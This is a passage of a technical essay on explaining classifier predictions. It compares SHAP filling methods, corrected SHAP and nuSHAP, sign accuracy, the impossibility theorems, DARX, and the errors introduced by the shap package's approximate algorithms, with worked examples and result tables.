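Janzing and colleagues argue for independent filling on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the classifier. The real characteristics may influence each other in unknown ways, but the classifier computes its output from the numbers alone, so the causal relation between the numbers and the output is fully known. To find the effect of one number, we should set it and leave the others unchanged. Conditional filling changes the others too, which mixes their effects with the effect being measured. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP scores by conditional filling and offered independent filling as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues conclude that independent filling should be the definition, and they warn other researchers against "improving" the software by computing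 conditional averages more precisely.

They support this with experiments on linear models. In one, they repeatedly picked four features at random from a data set of smartphone movement recordings, trained a model to predict one from the other three, and compared the scores with $\alpha_j(x_j-E[X_j])$, where $\alpha_j$ is the model's coefficient for feature $j$. Independent filling computes exactly this formula for a linear model, so its scores came much closer. The experiments therefore measure how far the two versions differ and cannot show which is right.

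Chen and colleagues argue that neither version is right in general. They call independent filling "true to the model" and conditional filling "true to the data". One of their examples is a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using survey data on 25,535 people. Independent filling gives body mass index, which the model doesn't use, a score of zero, while conditional filling gives it part of the credit of the features it correlates with. They suggest that conditional scores can help when a lender removes a sensitive feature but the model relies on close substitutes for it, because the scores can reveal that reliance.

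They then compared the versions on two tasks. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by score, and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, starting with the highest ranked. Predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking from independent filling. This was almost inevitable, because $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ is how much the log-odds change when a feature moves to its average. Still, the task resembles the question a refused applicant wants answered.

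The second task was to find the genes that caused a drug response. Chen and colleagues took gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients, chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated the response from them. They then trained a lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than scores with independent filling, because they also give nonzero scores to genes that the model dropped. Independent filling did about as well when used with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while preparing the conditional scores took six hours.

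Critics usually object that independent filling creates impossible cases, such as a person with a toddler's height and an adult's weight, for which the model's output may be meaningless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites Aas, Jullum and Løland, who argue that this produces implausibly large scores for strongly correlated features.

Later proposals mostly try to account for how features are related in the data without giving a nonzero score to every correlated feature. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) fills in missing features according to what would happen if someone set the known ones, and gives a score of zero to a feature with no direct or indirect effect on the prediction. In the example with scores of 0.3 and 0.2, $x_2$, which the model doesn't use, would still score 0.2 if it causes $x_1$, but would score zero if $x_1$ causes $x_2$ or if a third variable causes both. The user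 has to know which of these is true to apply the method.

*RelShap* (2026) covers features computed from other features, such as an age group derived from an age. In a linear model with two features, it moves half of the derived feature's credit to the original feature, even if the model uses only the derived one. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) adopts a weaker form of Dummy, which requires a score of zero only if neither the model nor the probability distribution of the data depends on the feature.

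Researchers haven't agreed on one version of SHAP. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls conditional filling the standard and doesn't pursue the alternative. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated a fully independent version the clearest. That version draws every missing feature separately, whereas the more common one draws them together, which preserves their correlations. Both give unused features zero, but other scores can differ. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a function that multiplies two binary features that are always equal and are 1 half the time. At (1, 1), each feature gets 0.25 if SHAP draws missing features together and 0.375 if it draws them separately.

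Some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "irrelevant". Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish several meanings of a zero score. By their definitions, the unread $x_2$ is irrelevant to the function, because the output never depends on it. It is also irrelevant in the conditional statistical sense, because it adds no information about the output once $x_1$ is known. But it is relevant in the marginal statistical sense, because it helps to predict the output on its own, and its conditional score of 0.2 comes entirely from this relationship.

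Independent filling is the better choice for descriptive accuracy, which is about the classifier, while conditional filling suits questions about the world that produced the data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the independent version as crediting only features that the model actually uses. This is correct if "uses" means that the model uses the feature for at least one input. An auditor would be wrong to conclude from a nonzero score that the model used the feature for a particular applicant.

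### Corrected SHAP scores

To give zero to features that are irrelevant to a single prediction, the value function has to change more drastically. Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but replace the average prediction with

$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if fixing } S \text{ guarantees the output,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The idea comes from the study of voting power. A coalition either has enough votes to win or doesn't, and a voter's power depends on how often their joining a losing coalition makes it a winning one.

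In the toy example, with the probability of 0.60 as the output, a coalition guarantees the output only if it contains both *s* and *n*. When the features are added in random order, whichever of the two comes later completes the guarantee and gets the full credit of 1. Each comes later in half of the orders, so *s* and *n* each score 1/2. The features *d* and *h* never complete a guarantee, so they score zero.

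The same holds for all logically irrelevant features. If adding such a feature to a coalition produces a sufficient coalition, the result contains a minimal sufficient set. No minimal sufficient set includes an irrelevant feature, so the original coalition was already sufficient. Conversely, every relevant feature belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, which would be insufficient without it. Adding a feature also never makes a sufficient coalition insufficient, so a relevant feature's score is positive. A corrected score is therefore zero exactly when the feature is logically irrelevant.

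Requiring a guarantee gives irrelevant features a score of zero. Switching to a value of 0 or 1 is not enough. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, define an indicator that is 1 if the output counts as unchanged and 0 if it doesn't. If we apply ordinary SHAP to this indicator on the toy classifier, *d* still gets 0.026, because a devaluation makes a probability of 0.60 more likely on average, even though it guarantees nothing.

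The corrected scores meet the logical standard but not naive accuracy. In the either-or classifier at (1, 1), either feature is enough, so whichever is added first gets the credit and each scores 1/2, although changing either one alone leaves the probability the same. In the switch classifier at (1, 1, 1), where ordinary SHAP gives the switch zero, the corrected scores are 1/6 for the switch, 2/3 for the second feature and 1/6 for the third, although only the second can change the output by itself.

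These violations are unavoidable. Corrected scores always add up to 1 for a classifier that isn't constant, so at least one feature must get a nonzero score even when no single feature matters. The scores satisfy naive accuracy exactly when the prediction has only one minimal sufficient set, because every relevant feature is then also necessary.

The correction can hide differences in how strongly features affect the output, which is easiest to see on logistic regression. If the output is the exact probability, every feature the model uses is necessary, so only the complete set of them guarantees the output. With ten such features, each gets a score of 1/10, whether its coefficient is 5 or 0.005. Ordinary SHAP already satisfies naive accuracy on this model and also separates strong features from weak ones.

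Treating small changes in probability as no change restores some of the distinctions, but it makes the scores depend on a threshold. On the toy classifier, *s* has a score of 1/2 for any threshold below 0.4. At 0.4 or above, *s* has a score of zero and *n* has a score of 1. The corrected scores are also never negative, so they cannot distinguish reasons for a prediction from reasons against it.

### How nuSHAP compares with SHAP

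Checking whether a coalition guarantees an output can require a search through every possible input. The tool nuSHAP, which Marques-Silva and colleagues built to estimate corrected scores, avoids this by checking only a sample. It looks for a row whose output differs from the prediction but which matches the input on every feature in the coalition. If it finds one, the coalition is not sufficient. Otherwise, nuSHAP treats the coalition as sufficient. The tool repeats this for coalitions taken from many random orders of the features.

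When the sample contains every possible input, irrelevant features get a score of exactly zero because they get no credit in any order. With a smaller sample, they can get a nonzero score. Suppose the sample for the toy classifier has just two rows, the actual input and the input with all four features at −. Any one feature is enough to tell the rows apart, so every coalition except the empty one looks sufficient and all four features get 1/4. An unused feature would also get a share. Sundararajan and Najmi found a similar problem with conditional averages on sparse data. Marques-Silva and colleagues accept that explanations from a sample accurately describe the data but not necessarily the model.

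Létoffé and colleagues compared how SHAP and nuSHAP rank features on eleven data sets, using 50 test cases for each tabular data set and 20 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They gave nuSHAP the same samples that SHAP drew. They compared the top five features using rank-biased overlap, which gives a weight of 1/2 to agreement on the top feature, 1/4 to the overlap between the top two, 1/8 to the overlap between the top three, and so on.

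They ranked SHAP's scores by signed value and by absolute value, so the table gives both mean overlaps where they differ. The last column gives the average overlap expected between two random rankings.

| Data set | Classifier | Features | Mean overlap | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | decision tree | 4 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| mux6 | decision tree | 6 | 0.69, 0.70 | 0.30 |
| corral | logistic regression | 6 | 0.50, 0.53 | 0.30 |
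| spambase | nearest neighbours | 57 | 0.41, 0.42 | 0.03 |
| adult | logistic regression | 14 | 0.31, 0.37 | 0.13 |
| dna | boosted trees | 180 | 0.17, 0.43 | 0.01 |
| connect-4 | nearest neighbours | 42 | 0.19, 0.21 | 0.04 |
| spectf | nearest neighbours | 44 | 0.19, 0.20 | 0.04 |
| clean1 | boosted trees | 166 | 0.12, 0.17 | 0.01 |
| coil2000 | boosted trees | 85 | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.02 |
| MNIST | neural network | 784 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

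Létoffé and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the tools. That fits MNIST and perhaps coil2000, but it overstates the disagreement on the other data sets. Identical rankings of iris's four features would have an overlap of 0.94, so the mean of 0.84 is close to full agreement. On spambase, the overlap is more than ten times what would be expected by chance. However, the overlap varies widely between cases, and on most of the data sets it is near zero for some and above 0.8 for others.

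Ties may account for part of the disagreement. On the toy classifier, ranking the features by absolute SHAP score gives the order *n*, *s*, *h*, *d*. The corrected scores tie *n* with *s* and *h* with *d*. The overlap is 0.94 if the software breaks both ties to match SHAP's order and 0.40 if it breaks both the other way, even though the scores are the same.

Even very low overlap between SHAP and nuSHAP would not show which describes the classifier better. Raskutti and colleagues warn against comparing methods unless they target the same kind of irrelevance, and these two do not. SHAP divides a difference from the average among the features, while nuSHAP measures how often a feature completes a guarantee. A direct test would count how many of each tool's selected features can change the prediction, alone or as part of a minimal set. nuSHAP took about 49 seconds per MNIST image and SHAP about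 281, but SHAP was faster on the smallest tables.

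## Whether the sign of a score can be trusted

Someone who sees these scores will probably try to change the features with negative scores and leave those with positive scores as they are. This makes sense only if the signs match what happens when the features change.

Sign accuracy turns this into a formal requirement. Suppose a classifier predicts the class value $\omega$ for an input $x$, and the explanation gives feature $i$ a positive score. Then

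$$P(C=\omega\mid x)>P(C=\omega\mid x')$$

must hold for every input $x'$ that differs from $x$ in feature $i$ alone. If the score is negative, the probability at $x$ must be lower than at every such $x'$.

Albini and colleagues prove that an explanation that satisfies sign accuracy also satisfies naive accuracy, assuming each feature has at least two possible values. This is because sign accuracy requires every alternative value to change the probability, while naive accuracy requires only one to do so. So the explanations that violate naive accuracy in earlier sections also violate sign accuracy. In SHAP's explanation of the toy prediction for *e*, the devaluation *d* and the housing market *h* fail both requirements, while *s* and *n* pass both.

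The converse is false. Albini and colleagues found sign failures even on trained naive Bayes classifiers where they found no violations of naive accuracy.

### The average and the alternatives

Suppose a feature has three equally likely values, which add 0, 0.3 and 0.4 to the probability regardless of the other features. On average, the feature adds 0.233. If SHAP fills in missing features independently of the known ones, the feature's score is the amount its actual value adds minus this average.

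| Actual value | Addition | SHAP score | Effect of moving to each of the other values |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0 | −0.233 | +0.3, +0.4 |
| second | 0.3 | +0.067 | −0.3, +0.1 |
| third | 0.4 | +0.167 | −0.4, −0.1 |

The first and third values have the right sign. The second value scores about +0.07, which is wrong because moving to the third value raises the probability by 0.1. A negative score would also be wrong, because moving to the first value lowers the probability by 0.3. Only a score of zero would satisfy sign accuracy, even though the feature affects the probability.

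SHAP compares the actual value with an average that depends on how common each value is. If 80% of people had the third value and 10% had each of the others, the average addition would be 0.35, and the second value's score would change sign, to −0.05, even though the classifier was the same.

LIME has the same problem. In the original example, the second value gets a coefficient of 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 with unlimited neighbours, because the other two values add 0.2 on average.

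The more values a feature has, the more often its scores violate sign accuracy. If ten values all have different effects, only the values with the highest and lowest effects can have scores with the correct sign. In a logistic regression that uses age, SHAP's score for age violates sign accuracy for almost everyone who is neither the youngest nor the oldest possible age, even though exact SHAP always satisfies naive accuracy on this model.

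Whether a score meets the sign accuracy requirement also depends on how the data are coded. Suppose a feature has two values, and the person's value adds 0.4 while the other adds 0. A positive score is then correct. But if the data set splits the person's value into two codes that the classifier treats identically, a positive score violates sign accuracy, because switching between the two codes doesn't change the probability. This seems too strict. A milder version could allow a positive score as long as some alternative lowers the probability and none raises it.

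That change would not fix the problem with the second value in the table, where I think the dispute is about what a sign should mean. If the person switched to one of the other two values at random, the probability would fall by 0.1 on average, so SHAP's positive score correctly describes a random change. But a person who can choose would pick the third value, and the positive score suggests they would gain nothing by changing.

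### Features with two values

A feature with two values can change in only one way at a given input, so it can't have mixed effects there. The sign of its score can therefore be trusted under exact SHAP with independent filling, if the features don't interact.

The sign of a two-valued feature's SHAP score is correct if the probability is a strictly increasing function of a sum of one-feature terms, as in a logistic regression without product terms. If the feature's actual value contributes more to the sum than its alternative does, the actual value gives the higher probability whatever the other features are. Adding the feature to a coalition replaces a mixture of the two values with the actual one, so the average prediction rises for every coalition and the score is positive. This sign is correct because changing only that feature at the actual input lowers the probability. The same argument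 in reverse covers negative scores, and a feature whose two values contribute equally scores zero.

When features interact, a score can have the wrong sign even if the features are binary. For example, a hypothetical model could predict whether a patient will have a fever based on whether they have an infection and whether they take a drug that treats the infection but can itself cause a fever.

| Takes the drug | Has the infection | Probability of fever |
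|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 |
| yes | no | 0.8 |
| no | yes | 1 |
| no | no | 0 |

For a patient with the infection who takes the drug, the probability is 0.9. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average is 0.675. It is 0.85 if only the drug is known and 0.95 if only the infection is known. The drug's SHAP score is therefore

$$\tfrac12(0.85-0.675)+\tfrac12(0.9-0.95)=0.0625.$$

The drug's positive score indicates that it is a reason for the fever, but stopping the drug would raise the probability of fever from 0.9 to 1. Naive accuracy does not rule this out, because each feature can change the prediction on its own. The score is positive because the drug raises the probability a lot in people without the infection, but this patient has the infection.

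LIME does worse: it gives the drug a coefficient of 0.25 with unlimited neighbours and the default kernel width for two features. The coefficient becomes negative only at widths below about 0.49, less than half the default.

### The impossibility theorems

These examples could be unlucky cases that a better scoring method would avoid. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, rule this out for a large family of methods. They prove that methods in this family, which includes SHAP, can do no better than random guessing when somebody uses the scores to infer how a model behaves near an input. The theorems concern continuous features and depend on the following assumptions:

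- **Completeness.** This is the same condition as local accuracy, with the average prediction taken over a baseline distribution.
- **Linearity.** If a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score that its own function would give it.
- **A moderately rich class of models.** The model could behave in various ways near the input and, independently of that, in various ways farther away. Neural networks easily satisfy this.
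- **A baseline that reaches beyond the neighbourhood.** Some of the values used for comparison lie outside the region that the user is asking about.

The first two assumptions determine the scores for any model of the form $g_1(x_1)+\dots+g_m(x_m)$. Feature $j$ must get

$$\phi_j=g_j(x_j)-E[g_j(X_j)],$$

where $X_j$ follows the baseline distribution. The first term depends only on the model's value at the input, and tells us nothing about whether $g_j$ is rising or falling there. The second term is an average over the whole range, so values far from the input can make it large or small.

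Suppose a model has one feature, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the feature's actual value is 0.5. The model's output rises steadily from 0.4 to 0.6 as the feature goes from 0.4 to 0.6, and is 0.25 everywhere else. The average output is 0.3, so the feature's SHAP score is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If the output instead fell steadily from 0.6 to 0.4 over the same range, the output at 0.5 and the average would not change, so the score would still be 0.2.

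| Output outside the stretch | Score if the output is rising at 0.5 | Score if it is falling at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The sign depends entirely on the model's output far from the input. (The jumps at 0.4 and 0.6 are not essential, since steep slopes would do just as well.)

The two models in the first row both have a score of 0.2, but the output is rising in one and falling in the other. Someone who sees only the score has to guess the direction the same way for both. If they say "rising" 70% of the time, they are right about the rising model 70% of the time and about the falling one 30% of the time. The two success rates add up to 100% whatever rule they use, as they would with a coin toss.

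The theorems don't contradict the result that the sign can be trusted for a binary feature in a model without interactions. Such a feature has only one alternative value, so no third value can shift the average. The three-value example is the smallest additive case in which the sign can mislead. In the fever model, people without the infection affect the average as the distant values do in that example.

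The theorems don't apply to LIME, because it lacks local accuracy, and they don't settle what happens to SHAP with conditional filling. But LIME's binning of numerical features creates a similar problem. If LIME draws values evenly within a bin, reversing the model's direction inside the bin doesn't change the explanation.

These worst-case results show that models with the same scores and opposite behaviour exist, but a user may have good reason to believe that their own model is unlike these. For example, a user who knows that a model is linear can use a feature's score and average to work out whether increasing the feature raises or lowers the model's output.

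### How much the user already knows

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, represent this background knowledge as a class of functions that the model could be. The user first learns the prediction at one input, which rules out some of the functions, and then sees the explanation, which may rule out more. An explanation is informative if, for a large enough random sample of other inputs, it has some chance of ruling out a pattern of predictions that was still possible before the user saw it.

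Günther and colleagues prove that a SHAP explanation with independent filling is never informative for decision trees of unlimited depth over continuous features. Its scores depend only on the overall average prediction and on the predictions at inputs that share at least one exact value with the input being explained. A random input almost never shares one. A deep enough tree can therefore put each sampled input in a tiny region of its own, give it any prediction, and still produce the original SHAP scores.

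The same holds for additive models whose terms are trees of unlimited depth, even though SHAP returns exactly $g_j(x_j)-E[g_j(X_j)]$ for them, which is usually regarded as a success. The scores are correct, but they do not restrict what the model predicts for a random sample of other people.

SHAP becomes informative if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ different outputs, so a large enough sample contains them all, and no further outputs can be added to change the scores. Günther and colleagues suggest giving users such information about a model's simplicity or robustness along with the explanation.

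An informative explanation can still have misleading signs. For example, a tree of depth two can divide a numerical feature into three equally likely ranges with outputs of 0, 0.3 and 0.4. SHAP is informative for trees of this depth, but it gives the middle range a positive score even though moving to the third range would raise the output.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a limit on ranking features, rather than on determining their signs. When features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same linear information, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Models that predict almost equally well can rank two such features in opposite orders, so a faithful ranking may change when someone retrains the model. The proof has a computer-checked version in the proof language Lean. Sign accuracy avoids this problem because it is measured on one fixed classifier.

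Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task and then running the model repeatedly to solve it directly. One such task is recourse, which means finding a change that would reverse a decision. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) proposes scoring each feature by how likely changing it is to reverse the decision. In its experiments on lending models, the features that SHAP and LIME ranked highest could be uninformative or misleading for recourse. In one case, 22.2% of the people a model rejected could do nothing to change the decision, so any list of features would have misled them about their chances.

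### DARX

Albini and colleagues' own method also relies on running the classifier again. They call it DARX, short for dialectically accurate relational explanations. It checks each direct link in the structural description in turn:

1. Set the first variable of the link to each of its alternative values, leaving the other inputs to the second variable as they are.
2. If every alternative lowers the probability of the second variable's predicted value, include the link as a positive reason.
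3. If every alternative raises it, include the link as a negative reason.
4. Otherwise leave the link out.

The explanation satisfies structural accuracy because it contains only direct links. It also satisfies sign accuracy, because steps 2 and 3 repeat the definition of sign accuracy. Naive accuracy follows from sign accuracy.

For the toy prediction, DARX includes four of the five links, leaving out the one from the devaluation to consumer confidence. Bad news is a positive reason for the drop in confidence, and the healthy housing market is a negative one. The drop in confidence is a positive reason for the problematic event *e*, and the share price is a negative one.

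Albini and colleagues also define versions of LIME and SHAP that score each direct link separately and so satisfy structural accuracy by construction. But the SHAP version still attributes the drop in confidence to the devaluation, which violates the other two requirements.

Every link in DARX's graph is accurate, but a reader who combines two links in a chain can reach a false conclusion about the final prediction. The graph shows the housing market counting against the drop in confidence, and the drop counting for *e*. Changing *h* alone has no effect on P(*e*=+), even though the two links together suggest that the housing market counts against *e*.

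The method is cheap, with a cost at most proportional to

$$t_p\sum_{V}|\Omega_V|,$$

where $t_p$ is the time for one prediction and $|\Omega_V|$ is the number of values that variable $V$ can take. In Albini and colleagues' experiments, a prediction took between 3 microseconds and 436 milliseconds, depending on the classifier. At the slowest speed, ten variables with five values each would need about 22 seconds for 50 predictions. LIME's default of 5,000 neighbours would take about 36 minutes.

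Because of the guarantee, DARX sometimes reports little or nothing. Its explanation is empty for the either-or classifier at (1, 1), where changing either feature alone does not change the probability, and for more than half of the inputs to the nine-feature majority classifier.

DARX also omits features with mixed effects. In the three-value example, it omits the second value because one alternative lowers the probability and the other raises it. In a model that uses age, income and blood pressure in the ordinary way, it might omit all three for a typical person. A reader can't distinguish such a feature from one the classifier never uses.

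This loss seems unnecessary, because DARX has already computed the effect of every alternative before leaving the feature out. An explanation could report that the first value would lower the probability by 0.3 and that the third would raise it by 0.1. That would take no further predictions, although the list could be long for a feature with many values.

### How people read the signs

Sign accuracy matters more if people take a positive sign to mean that the feature raises the probability. Albini and colleagues tested this with 72 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Only 40 passed the attention checks, which included simple questions about what was on the screen and timers to catch people who clicked too quickly.

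The participants saw predictions from a naive Bayes classifier that uses six features, such as wind strength and the size of the altimeter error, to recommend a control mode for a space shuttle. Each of the six questions showed a DARX graph with the predicted probability, then a second graph with one more reason added. A green arrow with a plus sign marked a positive reason and a red arrow with a minus sign marked a negative one. Participants had to say whether the probability would increase, decrease or stay the same, and could answer that they didn't know.

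Most answers matched the expected reading, that a positive reason would increase the probability and a negative one would decrease it. Participants who gave consistent answers to more of the questions were also more likely to agree with this reading. The results were highly significant against a null hypothesis that half of the answers would match by chance, which is a fairly demanding comparison because participants had four options.

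The result is believable but not very surprising, since a green arrow with a plus sign practically suggests the answer. It also isn't evidence for sign accuracy over weaker readings of a sign. Participants were asked what happens when a reason is added to the graph, but not what would happen if the wind strength took each of its other values. Someone who reads a positive score as a push above the average, as SHAP defines it, would have given the same answers.

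All the graphs in the study came from DARX, so it tests how people read signs but cannot show whether LIME or SHAP misleads them. A direct test would show people a SHAP explanation in which a feature has a middle value and a positive score, and ask how they expect each alternative value to change the probability. If most people expected every alternative to lower it, that would be much stronger evidence that sign accuracy is the right requirement.

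## What approximate SHAP implementations add to the error

The SHAP scores calculated by hand in earlier sections are exact, but most software only estimates SHAP scores. Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore distinguish theoretical SHAP scores from the numbers the SHAP tool returns. The estimates could fail in ways that the exact scores don't.

Exact SHAP scores take a lot of computation because the number of coalitions doubles with each added feature, and each coalition's value is an average over a set of background rows, which supply values for the missing features. With twenty features and 100 background rows, one explanation requires about 105 million predictions. These would take about five minutes with the fastest classifier in Albini and colleagues' experiments and nearly a year and a half with the slowest.

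Shapley values can be computed faster for some kinds of model. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, mention linear models and decision trees. Huang and Marques-Silva use an exact algorithm for a class of logical circuits that includes binary decision trees. For an arbitrary model, such as a deep neural network, the usual solution is to evaluate only a sample of the coalitions.

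Albini and colleagues report, as a side observation backed by an experiment in their appendix, that approximate SHAP software also violates naive accuracy. This is expected, because exact SHAP violates it too. To find out what error the approximation adds, we need a feature whose exact score is zero. With independent filling, an unused feature has an exact score of zero, so a good test of each algorithm is whether it always gives unused features a score of zero.

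### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling draws a random sample of the possible feature orders. For each order, it adds the features one at a time and records how much the average prediction changes at each step. A feature's estimated score is the average of its recorded changes.

An unused feature scores exactly zero if the evaluations before and after it joins the coalition use the same background rows. The two sets of inputs then differ only in that feature, so the classifier's predictions are identical row by row.

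If the software drew fresh rows for each evaluation, this would no longer hold. The toy classifier does not use the share price *s* to predict *c*. But with 100 fresh rows per evaluation, adding *s* to the empty coalition would typically appear to change the average by about 0.045, by chance. For comparison, the devaluation *d*, which the classifier does use, has an exact score of only 0.04 for *c*.

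The shap package, the standard software for SHAP, uses the same background rows throughout and goes through each feature order forwards and then backwards. One pass in each direction gives the exact scores if features interact only in pairs, because each feature joins once before and once after every other feature.

The toy prediction for *e* involves an interaction between *d*, *h* and *n*, so one pass isn't enough to get the exact scores. The devaluation, *d*, changes the average only when it joins before both *h* and *n*. In a third of passes it joins between them, so it changes the average in neither direction of the pass and its estimated score is exactly zero. In the rest, the estimate is about 0.038 or 0.039, compared with an exact score of 0.026. After ten passes, the chance that *d* still has an estimated score of zero is about 1 in 59,000.

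### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP estimates all the scores at once by regression. It uses the fact that the exact scores minimise

$$\sum_{S} w(|S|)\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i-\bigl[v(S)-v(\emptyset)\bigr]\Bigr)^2,\qquad w(s)=\frac{1}{\binom{m}{s}\,s\,(m-s)},$$

where $m$ is the number of features and $S$ runs over every coalition except the empty and full ones. The scores must also add up to $v(F)-v(\emptyset)$, where $F$ is the full set of features. Kernel SHAP evaluates a sample of the coalitions and fits the regression to those alone.

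The regression can give an unused feature a large score. Suppose there are three features, and a coalition has value 1 if it contains both features 1 and 2, and 0 otherwise. Feature 3 is unused, so the exact scores are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. With three features, all the weights are equal.

Now suppose the sample contains only the coalitions {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. Each is worth 0, so the regression minimises

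$$\phi_1^2+\phi_2^2+(\phi_1+\phi_3)^2.$$

The scores must add up to 1, so $\phi_1+\phi_3$ equals $1-\phi_2$. The best fit is therefore $\phi_1=0$, $\phi_2=1/2$ and $\phi_3=1/2$. Feature 1 has a score of zero and feature 3 has half the total, even though the outcome depends on feature 1 and not on feature 3.

In this sample, feature 1 appears without feature 2 twice, and no coalition contains both 2 and 3. Paired sampling reduces such imbalances by including the complement of every sampled coalition. Here the only missing complement is {2, 3}, because {2} and {1, 3} are already each other's complements. With {2, 3} added, the regression minimises

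$$\phi_1^2+(1-\phi_1)^2+\phi_2^2+(1-\phi_2)^2,$$

which gives the exact scores of 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

Pairing each coalition with its complement can still leave errors in the scores. Suppose there are four features, and a coalition is worth 1 only if it contains features 1, 2 and 3. The exact scores are 1/3 for each of those and 0 for feature 4. A sample of all eight coalitions of one or three features is fully paired, but the fitted scores are 3/8, 3/8, 3/8 and −1/8, so the unused feature appears to count against the outcome. Adding the six coalitions of two features corrects this. Permutation sampling with shared background rows would give feature 4 a score of zero after a single ordering.

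As Musco and Witter describe, the shap package pairs its coalitions. It also evaluates every coalition of a given size when its budget allows. The default budget is 2,048 coalitions plus two per feature, enough to cover every coalition for up to 11 features. With 20 features, it covers all 420 coalitions of 1, 2, 18 or 19 features and samples from the remaining million or more.

The package's Kernel SHAP also uses the lasso to select features before the final fit. Older versions did this when they had sampled less than a fifth of the coalitions, and with sixteen features the default budget covers about 3% of them. Versions from 2025 keep at most ten features by default. The selection can remove features that matter as well as unused ones, which may be why SHAP left out some of the relevant features in the Votes classifier.

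### TreeSHAP and the defaults of the shap package

TreeSHAP uses the structure of a decision tree to avoid going through the coalitions one by one. It has two versions, which fill in missing features differently.

If the user supplies background data, TreeSHAP computes exact scores for independent filling from those rows. An unused feature then gets a score of zero, apart from rounding errors, which can leave it with a score of around $10^{-17}$. A rule that accepts any nonzero score would count that feature as a reason.

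Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no background data. When it reaches a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training rows went each way. A feature that appears in no split always gets a score of zero, but a feature that the tree splits on can get a nonzero score even if it makes no difference to the tree's output.

Take the earlier example of a classifier whose output equals $x_1$, with two features that are each 1 half the time and agree in 90% of the data. Three different trees compute this output. At the input (1, 1), path-dependent TreeSHAP gives them these scores:

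| Tree | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| splits on $x_1$ only | 0.5 | 0 |
| splits on $x_1$, then on $x_2$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| splits on $x_2$, then on $x_1$ | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In the third tree, 90% of the training rows in the branch where $x_2 = 1$ also have $x_1 = 1$, so knowing that $x_2 = 1$ raises the average output, as it does with conditional filling. In the second tree, the split on $x_2$ is too far down the tree to have this effect.

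A learning algorithm that chose the best first split would pick $x_1$, so a single tree would rarely have the third form. Trees in a random forest often have it, because the forest's training algorithm considers only a random selection of the features at each split.

More computation would not change the 0.2, because path-dependent TreeSHAP calculates its own value function exactly. The error comes from that value function, which depends on the tree's structure as well as its predictions. If the features are independent in the training data, the branch weights match the features' overall frequencies and this error disappears. A tree that reproduced the toy classifier would then give *d* the usual 0.026.

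In the shap package's 2025 releases, the general-purpose explainer chooses an algorithm based on the model, using a formula for linear models and TreeSHAP for trees. For other models with tabular background data, it evaluates every coalition of features if there are at most ten features and uses permutation sampling if there are more. Kernel SHAP runs only when the user requests it.

For most models, the default algorithms give unused features a score of zero. Trees are the main exception, because TreeSHAP uses the path-dependent version when the user supplies only a model. Supplying only a model is the shortest way to call TreeSHAP and probably a very common one.

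### Background rows

If the user supplies a background table with more than 100 rows, the general-purpose explainer also draws a sample of 100 by default. All the scores then describe how a prediction differs from the average prediction over those 100 rows, which may not match the average over the full data.

For the toy classifier, the score of *d* is an average over the background rows, and only rows with *d*, *h* and *n* all at − contribute to it. These make up an eighth of the possible inputs. With 100 random background rows, the score is still 0.026 on average, with a typical error of about 0.007. The typical error for *h* is about 0.010.

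With only ten background rows, there is a 26% chance that none has all three features at −. In that case *d* gets a score of exactly zero. The explanation no longer includes *d*, but only because the sample happened to leave out the inputs where *d* matters.

### A comparison with exact scores

Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP tool with exact values on six small datasets with binary features and two classes. For each dataset, they trained a decision tree in which no path tests a feature twice, then converted it into a circuit for their exact algorithm. They gave SHAP data sampled uniformly from each circuit's inputs, so that both calculations would assume the same distribution. They explained the prediction for every possible input, 3,200 in all.

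The SHAP tool's scores never matched the exact scores, so the study compared the order in which each ranked the features. For each input, it counted the pairs of features that the tool put in the wrong order.

| Dataset | Features | Pairs | Inputs | Order fully correct | More than four wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corral | 6 | 15 | 64 | 0 | 4 |
| mux6 | 6 | 15 | 64 | 50 | 0 |
| xd6 | 9 | 36 | 512 | 0 | 448 |
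| 3of9 | 9 | 36 | 512 | 63 | 60 |
| mof3710 | 10 | 45 | 1,024 | 0 | 1,024 |
| par5+5 | 10 | 45 | 1,024 | 0 | 723 |
| all | | | 3,200 | 113 | 2,259 |

The order was fully correct for only 3.53% of the inputs, and more than 70% had over four pairs in the wrong order. Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that SHAP is a flawed measure of importance as defined by exact Shapley values.

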